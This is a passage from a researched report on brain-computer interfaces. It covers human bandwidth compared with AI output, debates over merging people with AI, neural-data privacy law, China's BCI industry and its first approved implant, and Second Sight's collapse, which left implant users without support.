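Part of the reason is evolutionary. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their main rhythms run at similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that the brain may have to keep pace with muscles, which work in much the same way across mammals. If so, a brain separated from its body would still run at roughly the speed of that body. There is much less evidence for this idea than for the measured rates.

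Jiang's more practical point is about consent. He separates what an interface can record, what a decoder can extract from the recording, and what a person chooses to express. Adding electrodes increases how much can be recorded and often how much can be extracted, but people prepare words they never say and movements they then cancel. The user has to select and approve the output before it counts as theirs, and approving takes time. Predictive software can reduce the number of choices, as autocomplete does, so further gains are possible, but they shrink as approval takes up more of the total time.

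Other scientists have objected to the figure of 10 bits. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". However, he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, and giving instructions to an AI system is a conscious task.

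Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has a stake in high-capacity implants, argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a slow decision may still need a detailed recording. A police camera needs many pixels to read a number plate, even though the plate contains only a few characters. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a thought speed of 10 bits per second makes electrodes unnecessary. T15's implant, for example, reduces millions of voltage readings to a few words.

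Angle also thinks that task scores miss much of what people want. Describing the position of 14 major joints, with 10 possible positions each, 10 times a second takes about 465 bits per second. A paralysed person could use a few words to tell a robot to play golf, but they would not be playing themselves. Zheng and Meister had suggested that voice commands would serve most paralysed people, but Angle's argument is stronger here because many patients want their own movement back.

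But Angle's defence does little to support Musk's case. He accepts that the mind seems to limit the body, and admits that this overturns the idea of a BCI as a way to transcend human limits. He argues for a high-capacity link because it would offer richer experience and more natural control, neither of which would help a person keep up with a fast machine.

The link might be more useful for sending information from the machine to the person. Reading is already several times faster than typing, and a device that put information straight into the brain might in theory be faster still. Jiang finds it implausible that physical skills could be uploaded. One pianist's brain activity would not fit another's hands, muscles and habits. Stimulation might speed up practice but would not replace it.

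An AI system writing 100 words a second would produce about 500 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. A person whose brain-computer interface doubled their output to 20 bits per second would still be 25 times slower, and companies can run many copies of an AI system at once.

### Whether a link would give people control

Solving the bandwidth problem would let a person express wishes to an AI system more quickly, but the system would still need a reason to act on them. The connection alone would not provide one if the system could do the work without the person.

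Scott Alexander makes a version of this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He expects that people and AI will not merge by default. He points out that surgeons could have implanted swords in people's arms, but nobody wanted them, and that a calculator in the head is not much better than one in the hand. A real merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it would be unclear whether it still belonged to the same person.

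Alexander's best evidence comes from chess. For about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone. Then the programs improved until the human added nothing. Alexander thinks the same could happen elsewhere. A person with AI would outperform AI alone for a time, but later the person would only slow the AI down. Companies and armies would then have an incentive to remove the person, however well connected to the AI.

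Chess is an imperfect comparison because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In government or medicine, people disagree about the goal, and a person who adds no skill may still have the right to decide. But that right comes from laws and from AI systems designed to respect them, and a person could exercise it through a keyboard.

Other writers see joining people to AI as part of the solution. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* doubts that people will keep a collective grasp on the world without new technologies besides AI, and names a faster fusion of people and machines as one of them. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people are less tempted to hand the planning to an AI system if a person takes part in each step of a decision. He wrote that a BCI could cut the time for each exchange between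 the person and the AI from seconds to milliseconds.

Buterin makes the better argument for a BCI, since his concerns keeping people involved while their judgement still counts. But the measurements above are a problem for it, because the device may respond in milliseconds while the person still has to understand what they are approving. At 10 bits per second, someone who approved every step of a fast system's work would either slow it down or stop paying attention.

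Timing is also a problem. Linking people to AI would help most while people with AI still do better than AI alone. If ultrasound BCIs really are decades away, Merge Labs could easily miss that period. Neuralink is much closer to a product but still has few users.

Altman's reasoning avoids the bandwidth problem because he was less concerned with speed than with aligning the interests of people and machines. But physically connecting two parties does not align their interests. His own essay contains evidence of this in a remark about the internet: "I have a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do." The closer connection had given the algorithms more influence over him without giving him more control over them. A device that can also stimulate the brain could make that imbalance worse, depending on who writes its software and how they make money.

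Merge Labs could still be a good investment even though the merger argument is weak. A headset that let healthy people give simple commands without speaking might sell well even if it never helped anyone keep pace with AI.

### Who would control the recordings

A consumer BCI would record from people who are not patients and may not have a doctor or a trial's ethics board protecting their interests. The recordings could contain more than the commands a user meant to give. Speech implants can already pick up fragments of inner speech, and a device that images much of the brain might also capture mood or attention.

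UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. A guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions explains that companies should generally get a person's explicit opt-in, or have another legal basis, before they collect or share neural data. Products such as earbuds with neural sensors should have simple opt-out features. Workers should be free to refuse neurotechnology, and employers should not collect neural data outside working hours.

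The Recommendation also addresses the pressure that Bloomberg's investors expect. It says states should prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to use neurotechnology for enhancement, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. They should also ban the use of neural data in manipulative recommendation systems, restrict its use for "nudging", and prohibit marketing to people while they sleep. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but it could influence later laws, as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly influenced the European Union's AI Act.

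In the United States, the binding rules on neural data come mainly from the states. Colorado and California added such data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, with Connecticut's change taking effect in July 2026. Colorado requires consent but covers neural data only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone, so the law may not cover a device that only decodes commands. California lets people limit how companies use the data instead of requiring their consent first. Connecticut's law covers data from the central nervous system but not from the nerves in the limbs, which leaves out wristbands that pick up signals from the arm.

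It is unclear whether some of these laws cover ultrasound, because it measures blood flow. California excludes data that a company infers from non-neural information. Montana excludes the downstream physical effects of neural activity, such as changes in breathing or pupil size, and a company could argue that blood flow is one of those effects. A court might well reject that argument, since the measurement is meant to show what the brain is doing, but legislators wrote the definitions with electrical recordings in mind. UNESCO's text avoids this problem because it also covers other data that can reveal a mental state, including heart rate and eye movements.

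OpenAI's announcement describes AI that interprets a user's intent and adapts to each individual, which would require keeping some record of that person's brain activity. The announcement does not mention privacy. Before such a product goes on sale, its makers will have to decide where to store those records, whether they may train other AI models on them, and whether a user who stops paying can have them deleted.

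## China: state plans, the first approved implant and planned share listings

The companies described so far raised most of their money from private investors, whereas Chinese BCI companies get most of theirs from the state. Zhang Yutao, a partner at a Chinese fund that specialises in BCIs, estimates that government and industrial funds provide over 60% of the capital now entering the field, market-run funds 20% to 30%, and purely private investors about 10%. The estimate appears in Ding (2026), an article in the business magazine Caijing whose title translates as *Shanghai issues the first brain-computer interface prescription*.

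### How policy drew in capital

Beijing and Shanghai published plans to support BCI companies in January 2025. In July, seven national bodies issued a joint plan for the industry that aims to create two or three world-class companies by 2030. The 15th five-year plan, which sets China's economic priorities for 2026 to 2030, names BCIs as one of six industries of the future. The others are quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, AI-controlled robots and 6G, according to Huang (2026) in a second Caijing article, *Hot capital, few applications*. Ruberry (2026), in *China ramps up brain computer interface push*, attributes the government's support for BCIs to competition with Neuralink and an ageing population with more neurological disease.

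Provincial and city officials treat a five-year plan, which does not itself pay companies, as guidance on which industries to court, and many set up funds. In February 2026 a Beijing fund set aside 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) for BCIs and other future industries. Two districts of Nanjing followed in April and May with BCI funds of 300 million and 1 billion yuan. The funds may take years to invest these amounts.

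Zhang Yutao told Ding that local governments look at whether a company will bring production, jobs and tax revenue in return. NeuroXess, a Shanghai implant maker, fits this pattern. A state-owned financial group from Jiangxi province joined its October funding round, and the company is building its factory in Jiangxi.

Zhu Yixin, who co-founded a start-up developing a vision implant, told Huang that meetings with science and health officials go much more smoothly once a company has state investors. That helps in a business that depends on hospitals and regulators, but it also means a funding round may reflect how well a company fits a local plan as much as how good its device is.

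The National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public health insurance, removed another obstacle in March 2025 by creating separate price items for BCI procedures, giving hospitals an official basis for charging patients. In Beijing, Hubei and Zhejiang, the guide price is about 7,000 yuan for implanting a BCI and about 1,000 yuan for fitting one outside the head. Beijing's public insurance reimburses the implantation fee in full, while patients in the city of Ningbo first pay 10% themselves.

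These fees cover the procedure but not the device. The first approved implant has a list price of 475,000 yuan, so even full reimbursement of a 7,000-yuan fee would cover less than 2% of the combined cost.

### What the 7 billion yuan covers

ITjuzi, a Chinese database of start-up funding, recorded more than 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of investment in BCI companies in the first half of 2026. The companies raised 4.41 billion yuan in the first four months, more than in all of 2025. Ding gives a lower total for the half-year, 5.38 billion yuan from nearly 50 announced deals. The two sources may treat undisclosed amounts differently or define the industry differently.

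Both totals include headsets and other devices worn outside the body. BrainCo raised about 2 billion yuan in a single round, more than a quarter of ITjuzi's total and 37% of Ding's. Implant companies attracted more deals, and their typical round was larger, but BrainCo's round put non-invasive companies ahead in total money raised.

Large Chinese companies raised about $307 million up to mid-September, according to PL Neuro's list, which leaves out headset makers. Gestala raised $62 million of that in July, so the companies on the list raised at most $245 million, or roughly 1.7 billion yuan, in the first half of the year. Subtracting that and BrainCo's round from ITjuzi's total leaves nearly half the money, which presumably went to smaller implant companies, other makers of headsets and rehabilitation equipment, and companies whose devices stimulate nerves.

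Some of these businesses are only loosely connected to BCIs. An investor told Huang that some early projects in the field, including one he had backed, were brain stimulators for diseases such as Parkinson's, and that he would not call these devices BCIs. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found that 88% of Chinese BCI companies had chosen non-invasive devices, according to VCBeat's *An investor takes apart brain-computer interfaces* (2026). The 7 billion yuan is therefore good evidence of enthusiasm for neurotechnology in general, but a poor guide to how much China is spending on implants.

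### NEO: eight contacts and an air-powered glove

China's first approved implant, NEO-ONE SCI, comes from Neuracle, which two biomedical engineers from Tsinghua University founded in 2011. The company sold equipment for recording brain activity from the scalp for years before it began developing an implant in 2019.

To fit the device, a surgeon grinds a groove about 2 millimetres deep in the skull for a unit the size of two coins and places the electrodes on the dura. The device has eight contacts, compared with 256 in T15's brain and 1,024 in Neuralink's implant. The implanted unit receives power from a second unit outside the head and sends recordings back to it, both wirelessly. It has no battery, so patients don't need another operation to replace one.

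When the patient tries to grasp something, the software detects the attempt and an air-powered glove closes the hand. The glove can therefore help with a task even if the patient's own muscles never recover. Neuracle also hopes for some recovery. The brain receives the sensation of the hand closing just as the patient tries to close it, and the company thinks that repeating this many times strengthens the surviving nerve pathways.

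Neuracle measured the results with the Action Research Arm Test, in which patients pick up and move everyday objects. *How far is Neuracle from making a profit?* (Zhou, 2026), an article based on the company's prospectus, reports that every patient met the trial's threshold for a response with the glove on at 3, 6 and 12 months. Without it, 68.8% of patients had significantly better grasp scores at six months than before surgery, and 81.3% did at 12 months.

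Both percentages fit a group of 32 people, of whom 22 had improved at six months and 26 at 12 months, but they would also fit a group of 16.

The 100% response rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the patients could not grasp with their fingers and almost any of them would score better with a powered glove that closed at roughly the right time. The result shows that eight contacts can trigger the glove reliably enough to be useful, but patients may not have needed an implant to trigger it. Some people with neck injuries could operate a glove with a shoulder movement, a voice command or a scalp recording.

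The bare-handed improvement matters more because the glove could not have produced it directly. But the reported figures, like PRIMA's, include no comparison with similar patients who trained as hard without an implant. Practice can improve a weak hand, and some people keep recovering naturally after a spinal injury, depending on how long ago it happened and how much of the cord survived.

VCBeat reports that some people in the industry consider grasping too limited a function, and that an insider described improved bladder and bowel control in some patients. Better bladder control could matter more to a paralysed person than a stronger grip, so a trial should measure it properly.

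### Approval and the first prescription

China's medical device regulator approved NEO on 13 March 2026 for people aged 18 to 60 who are paralysed in all four limbs by a spinal cord injury in the neck and cannot grasp with their fingers. The approval does not cover ALS, stroke or speech. Chinese reports call NEO the first BCI implant approved anywhere, which is reasonable if the term excludes devices such as NeuroPace's epilepsy neurostimulator.

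NEO had an insurance code within two days of its approval, and Shanghai added it to its catalogue of medical supplies after ten days. The code and the catalogue entry let hospitals buy the device and charge for it, but they do not require public insurance to pay, as Cailian Press pointed out in *Neuracle seeks to raise 2.5 billion yuan* (2026).

Huashan Hospital in Shanghai issued the first prescription and performed the first commercial operation in July. Ding puts the price at about 400,000 yuan (nearly $60,000), of which the patient paid more than 300,000. Lü (2026), in *State investors lead NeuroXess's 700 million yuan round*, gives a higher list price of 475,000 yuan in 27 provinces.

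Shanghai's supplementary insurance scheme covers up to 150,000 yuan of materials for BCI surgery, Huxiu reported in *Neuracle races to become the first brain-computer interface stock* (2026). At the list price, a patient who received the maximum would still pay 325,000 yuan, which matches Ding's figure for the patient's share. Patients elsewhere may pay more, because Huxiu found no similar cover outside Shanghai.

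By the end of September, Neuracle had sold 13 devices, and surgeons had implanted eight of them. The company reported more than 70 orders, including both firm purchases and statements of intent. It can already make 500 implants a year, so production capacity is not limiting sales.

### Why a device outside the dura came first

Surgeons in Beijing implanted Neuracle's first NEO in October 2023, only three months before Noland Arbaugh received his Neuralink implant. Regulators approved NEO 28 months after its first trial case, while Neuralink did not receive permission to start its pivotal trial until November 2026.

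NEO's simple purpose explains much of the difference. The device has to recognise an attempt to grasp, which involves a large patch of motor cortex, so electrodes outside the dura can pick it up without detecting single neurons. Steering a cursor or choosing among 39 speech sounds takes far more information. NEO's purpose also made it easier to test, because doctors already had a standard way of scoring hand function.

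The surgery also carries less risk, because the dura stays closed and nothing pierces the brain. Lower risk makes it easier for a regulator to accept a modest benefit.

Official support probably also helped. NEO entered the regulator's special procedure for innovative devices in August 2024, and it received an insurance code two days after its approval, which suggests that the agencies had prepared together. The approval is therefore evidence that a simple implant can satisfy China's regulator, but weaker evidence of how quickly the FDA would have accepted the same data.

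The next approval may go to Beinao-1, another device that sits outside the dura. A Beijing research institute and the company NeuCyber developed it, and it has more than 100 channels. By June 2026, nearly 30 people had received the implant, and their devices had run for a combined 70,000 hours. If that total includes every hour since surgery, the average is about 100 days per person. Its confirmatory trial, roughly equivalent to a pivotal trial in the United States, began in March.

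Devices that enter the cortex are further behind. StairMed and another company began confirmatory trials in May. Registering a device in China's highest risk class usually takes at least two or three years, a registration specialist told Huang, so these companies may not have a product before 2028 or 2029.

### StairMed, NeuroXess, Gestala and BrainCo

| Company | Position of the device | Money raised in 2026 | Stage |
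|---|---|---|---|
| StairMed | Threads inside the cortex | 500 million yuan in March | Confirmatory trial since May |
| NeuroXess | On the brain's surface, under the dura | 700 million yuan in October | Registration trial since July |
| Gestala | Ultrasound through the skull | 150 million yuan in March, 420 million in July | No large trial |
| BrainCo | On the scalp or limb | About 2 billion yuan early in the year | Products on sale |

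StairMed's design is the closest to Neuralink's. Its flexible electrodes are a fifth the size of Neuralink's, according to VCBeat, and surgeons insert them through a small hole in the skull. StairMed announced a wireless system with 256 channels in December 2025. Alibaba led the March round. StairMed was the first BCI company that Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, had backed.

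NeuroXess, like Precision, places its electrodes on the brain's surface, but it already has a complete wireless implant, with the battery and processor in the chest. VCBeat reports that the company's first participant could control a cursor, a wheelchair and a mechanical hand five days after surgery and reached 5.2 bits per second. T15 averaged 2.90 bits per second, though the grids and scoring may differ. The result suggests that surface electrodes can control a cursor well.

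NeuroXess counts 65 clinical cases, according to Ifeng Technology's *NeuroXess completes 700 million yuan Series B* (2026). Many were probably short tests during brain surgery, because one outside estimate from May put the number of people with implants in all of China at only 40 to 60. The registration trial, involving nearly 20 hospitals, will test whether the implant safely restores some use of the arms to people with neck injuries.

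NeuroXess is also trying to collect data faster than a hospital trial allows. At its test site, SimLife, people use their implants for everyday tasks. According to Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroXess Is Filing to Go Public Before It Has an Approved Brain Implant* (2026), one participant left a flat, steered a wheelchair through a gate, found a shelf in a shop and paid, and completed the whole trip in a single attempt 84% of the time. NeuroXess says 20 people could train there at once and produce 18,000 hours of data a year, about 900 hours each. Neuralink has 50,000 hours in total, which the site could match in under three years if NeuroXess finds enough participants.

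Much of the October funding will go towards a 14,300-square-metre factory with a planned capacity of around 10,000 implants. NeuroXess wants to sell its device widely within two years, which would require unusually fast approval and far more buyers than the 13 Neuracle has found. The factory makes more sense as part of a deal with a provincial investor than as a response to demand.

Peng Lei, the former chief executive of NeuroXess, founded Gestala in January 2026 with Chen Tianqiao. Chen is the founder of Shanda, a technology group that has also invested in NeuroXess. Gestala raised 570 million yuan within about six months. It plans to use ultrasound to influence neurons and to read brain activity from blood flow, as Merge Labs may do, so it faces the same delay in reading activity and the same difficulty getting ultrasound through the skull. Ding found that no Chinese ultrasound BCI company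 had reached large-scale clinical trials by September 2026.

BrainCo sells bionic hands and legs, attention trainers and sleep devices, none of which need surgery. Its $1.3 billion valuation, which includes the new investment, is based partly on products already on sale. Constantin (2026), in *China's BrainCo bets brain tech is a headband, not surgery*, describes the approach as easier to scale than Neuralink's but much harder to regulate.

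### The planned listings

A fund eventually needs to sell its shares, and BCIs take a long time to develop. Zhang Yutao expects investors to wait seven to ten years after an implant company is founded before they can sell, and about five years for a non-invasive one. A stock-market listing is one way to let them sell, which helps explain why companies are applying to list so early.

Neuracle applied in June 2026 to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, under rules that admit some companies before they make a profit. It hopes to raise 2.5 billion yuan by selling up to 20 million shares, which would make up a quarter of the company. If it raises that amount by selling the full quarter, the company would be valued at 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion), roughly 93 times its 2025 revenue of 108 million yuan.

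Almost all of that revenue came from equipment that records from or stimulates the brain without surgery. Neuracle's loss grew from 50 million yuan in 2024 to 230 million in 2025, but 192 million of the 2025 loss was the accounting cost of shares awarded to the two founders. Excluding one-off items, the loss fell from 58 million yuan to 47 million. In the first half of 2026 the company lost 65 million yuan on revenue of 46 million, although its customers, mainly hospitals and universities, usually buy late in the year.

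Huxiu warns that the exchange could delist Neuracle if it makes a loss and has revenue below 100 million yuan in its fourth full year after listing. Neuracle's revenue is already just above that threshold without any implant sales. Investors could still overpay for a company with a small business, because the rule only protects them from companies with almost none.

On 29 September, Neuracle published its answers to the exchange's first round of questions, which Lü reported a month later as the latest step in its listing application. It also changed how it plans to use the money it raises, increasing research spending from 1.54 billion yuan to 1.78 billion and cutting production spending from 410 million to 174 million. The change is sensible because Neuracle can already make 500 implants a year and has sold 13. NeuroXess, by contrast, plans a much larger factory.

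BrainCo reportedly filed for a Hong Kong listing early in 2026 (Cailian Press, *Who will become the first brain-computer interface stock?*, 2026). The filing was confidential, so outside investors cannot yet examine the company's sales. Huang names the STAR Market instead, but Ding, writing for the same magazine 11 days later, agrees with Cailian Press that the listing is planned for Hong Kong.

Nexithon Technologies wrote that Chinese outlets had reported a prospectus from NeuroXess on 16 November. If that is right, NeuroXess is seeking public investors while its only registration trial is in its first months. Neuracle, by contrast, has an approved implant and a year of patient results that investors can examine.

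### What Caijing found in clinics and showrooms

Ding visited the BCI clinic at Tiantan Hospital in Beijing, where the neurosurgeon Yang Yi sees patients on Wednesday mornings. The 30 appointments each morning are nearly always full. About 10% of visitors reach a detailed assessment, and even fewer join a trial.

Some have had skull repairs or have lost large parts of the brain. Suitable patients are generally between 18 and 60, have been stable for more than six months, and can think clearly and cope with the training. One man hoped an implant would restore his speech after a stroke, but he could still say his name clearly. Yang explained that speech BCIs were for people with much more severe conditions.

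The low share shows that counting every disabled person as a potential customer is misleading, though it does not prove that demand is small, since anyone curious can book an appointment. Huxiu cites more than 28 million people in China with impairments from stroke or spinal injury. The founder of one BCI company told Ding that the technology would suit about 3 million, of whom fewer than 500,000 might accept an implant.

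Patients who qualify have to train hard. A man whom Ding calls Wang Mu received Beinao-1 in April after a car accident paralysed him. He trains for several hours a day and can now try to hold a cup. He hopes one day to dress himself and change his own incontinence pads. Yang repeatedly has to tell patients that, for now, their training mainly helps calibrate the machine to their brain signals.

Cost excludes many others. Huang found that BCI products with some real use start at around 100,000 yuan, while many of the disabled people who need them have little money. One buyer, born without a right hand, paid more than that for a bionic hand that reads muscle and nerve signals from his arm. He spent over four hours a day learning to use it. It has no sense of touch and its wrist does not turn, so he still does most things with his left hand. But he can now hold a bottle in the bionic hand and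 open it with his left.

Huang also tried a headset in the showroom of an unnamed non-invasive BCI company. A guide said it could make a robotic arm pick up a bottle of water. Huang expected to have to think about grasping, but the headset measured only attention. When the attention score passed 50, the arm performed a preprogrammed movement, whatever the wearer was thinking about. If Huang spoke and lost concentration, the arm let go of the bottle.

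The demonstration shows why a video of someone moving a machine "with their mind" is weak evidence of what a brain-computer interface can do. A single yes-or-no signal can start an elaborate movement, so a more useful test is how many different things the wearer can make the machine do. The headset was not on sale, and one demonstration cannot represent a whole industry.

Some investors share these doubts. In two years, Zhang Yutao's fund has met about 360 companies that describe themselves as BCI businesses, and judged that only 30% to 40% had a workable business and could meet the industry's expectations. Investors are so keen on the better-known companies that, according to reports Ding cites, the founder of one implant company charges them 5,000 yuan an hour for a meeting.

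### A shortage of trained staff

Even an affordable implant needs people who can choose the right patients, operate on them and then supervise months of training. Zhu Yixin told Huang that surgeons currently make a professional judgement at every stage from assessment to implantation. TMTPost's *Is the first brain-computer interface stock really coming?* (2026) says that an approved, listed company still faces a long process of clinical work and training doctors before it can become profitable.

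About 58 Chinese hospitals had a BCI ward, centre or clinic by May 2026, according to a national survey that Ding cites. Probably fewer can offer an implant, because a clinic can open before its staff have treated anyone. Doctors from one provincial hospital spent a month at Tiantan learning how to select patients, operate, run rehabilitation and measure results. Neuracle's device is available to hospitals in 27 provinces, but each new hospital will need a team with similar training before it can treat patients.

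## Second Sight: what happens to patients when the money runs out

For years after surgery, a person with an implant depends on its maker for spare parts, software and advice to other doctors. Second Sight Medical Products, a Los Angeles company, sold a retinal implant called Argus II, stopped making it in 2019 and nearly went out of business the following year. In an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, republished by StatNano (2022), Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris investigated what happened to the implant's users.

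### Crude vision for $150,000

Argus II was for people with retinitis pigmentosa. Like PRIMA, it sent pictures from a camera on a pair of glasses to a retinal implant, but in much less detail. A processor on the user's belt reduced each picture to 60 black-and-white pixels, one for each electrode.

Users saw patches of light and dark that changed as they moved their heads. Some could make out the stripes of a crosswalk, while others struggled with basic shapes. Jeroen Perk, in the Netherlands, used his device for up to nine hours a day and tried skiing and archery with it. Linda Kirk, in New York, found hers more distracting than useful and stopped using it after a couple of years. Aries Arditi, a principal investigator in the clinical trial, told Spectrum that many buyers were "relying on hope rather than proven performance". He also said Second Sight had stopped him from publishing a study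 that found weaknesses in the device. The company said it disagreed with his analysis and had discouraged him from publishing it.

Argus II received its CE mark in 2011 and FDA approval in 2013, according to Second Sight's *Form 10-Q* (2020), a quarterly report to US regulators. The FDA approved it under a Humanitarian Device Exemption, the route Science now wants to use for PRIMA. More than 350 people received the implant. It cost about $150,000 in the United States, roughly five times as much as other devices that stimulate nerves. One patient put the full cost, with surgery and rehabilitation, at $497,000, though insurers usually covered most of it.

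Even at that price, the company lost money. In the first three months of 2019, it had sales of $1.1 million and spent $2.1 million on selling and marketing. By March 2020 it had lost a total of $314 million, or nearly $900,000 for each person with an implant, although some of that paid for developing its next device. The exemption covered only rare diseases, which also left few buyers to share the costs. Robert Greenberg, a co-founder, said the market was smaller than the company had expected.

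### A promise with less than a year's money behind it

In July 2019 Second Sight told Argus II users in a letter that it was phasing out the implant to concentrate on Orion, which stimulates the brain's visual cortex and could help people whose eyes or optic nerves are too damaged for a retinal implant. The company promised that support would not change and that it would keep "a full team" of customer care and rehabilitation specialists. A former engineer told Spectrum that the company did little for Argus II after that.

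Second Sight had $31.7 million in cash at the end of March 2019 and $11.3 million at the end of the year. If it spent the money evenly, it had about $24 million when it sent the letter, enough for ten or eleven months, but the money lasted eight. On 30 March 2020, Second Sight (2020) announced that it would lay off about 84 of its 108 employees and intended to wind down, because the pandemic had left it unable to secure financing. It had $2.3 million left. The pandemic may have deterred investors, but the company would have needed new money within months anyway.

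Within weeks of Second Sight's collapse, most of its equipment was up for auction, including laptops and shelving. The company did not tell its patients about the collapse. Some found out when they had a medical problem and nobody answered the phone.

The company survived by selling shares, raising $6.6 million in May 2020 and $57.5 million in June 2021, and it promised to focus on Orion. Strickland said in a radio interview that it still had some spare glasses and processors for Argus II, but that most users apparently did not know this until the company wrote to them after the reporters began asking questions (Strickland and Harris (2022), in *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark*). Lack of money cannot fully explain that silence, since a letter to 350 people costs very little.

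### What the users lost

Ross Doerr received his implant in 2019 and learned early the next year that he was eligible for a software upgrade. When he later called his rehabilitation therapist, she told him the company had laid off her whole team and he would not get the upgrade. Terry Byland, who had a Second Sight implant in each eye, had heard about software that would raise the resolution to around 250 pixels, but no such upgrade reached users.

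Doerr then developed severe vertigo, and his doctor ordered an MRI scan to rule out a brain tumour. A scanner's magnetic field can interact with the implant, so hospitals were supposed to contact Second Sight first, but they could not reach anyone. Doerr had a CT scan instead, which found nothing, but he told Spectrum that he still did not know whether he had a tumour. His dentist was also afraid to take an X-ray.

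Perk's processor fell from his belt and shattered in November 2020. He asked other users and doctors for parts, and by February he had a working system again. Only the parts outside the body can be repaired this way. Barbara Campbell's implant shut down in a New York subway station in 2013, while Second Sight was still in business, and the company could not fix it. She left it in her eye because she thought another operation was too risky. So even a well-funded company could not have guaranteed lifelong vision.

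Users also need medical care if an old implant causes trouble. In an FDA-required study, researchers followed 30 patients between 2007 and 2019 and recorded 36 serious adverse events. Later patients seem to have done better. Of 244 people who received Argus II after its approval, 83% had no serious event within two years. But a doctor treating a late complication may now have no manufacturer to consult.

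The uncertainty was worse for the six people with Orion implants in their heads. Benjamin Spencer, who had been blind for 26 years, could walk through a grocery store without a cane when he used the implant. He told Spectrum that all the participants had considered having their implants removed while there was still funding. One had the device removed so that they could safely have an MRI scan. Spencer planned to have his removed at the end of the study and said he probably would not have joined if he had known what would happen.

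Losing support could affect users of newer BCIs even sooner. Argus II kept working for people whose hardware stayed intact, because it had no decoder to recalibrate. Neuralink's app includes a decoder and runs on phones and computers whose operating systems change. If nobody maintained the software, a user could lose control of those devices even if the implant were intact.

### Vivani, Cortigent and ClearOne

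In August 2022, Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing implants that release drugs. The combined company, Vivani Medical, names these implants as its main priority in its annual report, *Form 10-K*. Adam Mendelsohn, who ran Nano Precision Medical, had told Spectrum that he did not yet know what the merged company would owe Argus II and Orion users, but would try to do what was ethically right. He also wrote that the past was "simply not relevant to the new future".

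Vivani moved Second Sight's assets and some of its liabilities into a subsidiary, Cortigent, which says a six-year feasibility study of Orion ended in 2025 with promising results. Vivani Medical's *Commitments Disclosure* puts the cost of outside clinical services for that study and three required post-market studies at $17,000 in 2024 and $35,000 in 2025. Those sums may not include everything Vivani spends on its users, but they suggest very little clinical work.

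Cortigent has struggled to raise money of its own. It filed for a stock-market listing in 2023 but never completed it. Vivani Medical then planned to spin Cortigent off to Vivani's shareholders, but in October 2025 it withdrew the date it had set for deciding who would receive shares (Vivani Medical, 2025). In July 2026 Cortigent agreed to merge with ClearOne, a former maker of conferencing equipment that had sold nearly all of its business but kept its Nasdaq listing.

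The merger was still pending on 4 September, the date of ClearOne's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It depended on a share sale that had to raise at least $10 million and could raise up to $15 million. Koff (2026) estimated in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* that Orion might need ten times as much to reach its first commercial sale. Cortigent had no revenue, and its auditors doubted that it could stay in business. Any remaining duties to Argus II users could therefore end up with another company short of money.

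### A working implant that had to come out

NeuroVista's users faced a different problem, because their implant was experimental and the company closed before bringing it to market. Rita Leggett, an Australian, had had severe epilepsy since age three and could not go to the supermarket alone, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. The implant monitored her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medication or get somewhere safe.

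She lived happily with it for three years. In 2013 her neurologist told her that NeuroVista, which had spent $70 million on the device and its trial, had run out of funding. The people running the trial let her keep the implant for as long as they could. But there would be no company to help if the battery died, a lead broke or the site became infected.

Newspapers described the removal as forced. Leggett did consent, but her only alternative was to keep an unsupported device in her head. Frederic Gilbert, an ethicist who interviewed her regularly, co-wrote a case report, *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023). It argues that the implant had given her new abilities to act and that removing it took them away, possibly infringing her rights. According to the report, hers was the first known case of a patient whose sense of herself as someone able to act remained disrupted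 after a BCI was removed.

Interviews with one person cannot show how common such a loss is, but Ian Burkhart, who temporarily regained movement in his hand through an experimental implant, has also described feelings of loss. The legal scholar Nita Farahany argues that no patient should be forced to have an implant removed. A right to keep the implant would have helped Leggett only if someone had also paid to maintain it.

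### What the rules require

After an implant goes on sale, regulators mostly require companies to collect information. The FDA ordered the long-term study of Argus II, and manufacturers have to report serious adverse events. These requirements can help show that a device is harming people, but they provide no money for repairs. Harris said in the radio interview that it was legally unclear who was responsible for supporting Argus II users.

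US trial rules require researchers to tell participants whether treatment or compensation will be available if they are injured, but do not generally require researchers to provide either. Since its 2024 revision, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an ethical code for medical research, has required researchers and sponsors to arrange in advance for participants to keep an intervention that they still need and that has proved beneficial and reasonably safe. An ethics committee can approve exceptions, and the declaration is not itself law.

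Public funding does not guarantee support either. The US National Institutes of Health intended to give Orion's trial $6.4 million over five years, subject to annual approval, so the grant could end while patients still had their implants.

The companies that raised money in 2025 and 2026 have made few specific public promises to patients. Neuralink, Synchron and Science did not list a reserve for existing users when they announced how they would spend their new money. The patients in PRIMA's trials were lucky that Science bought the technology when Pixium failed. Participants' consent forms may promise more, but companies rarely publish them. Doerr has learned to be cautious about promises of lifetime support, which in his experience last only as long as the company that makes them.

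### Ways to pay for long-term support

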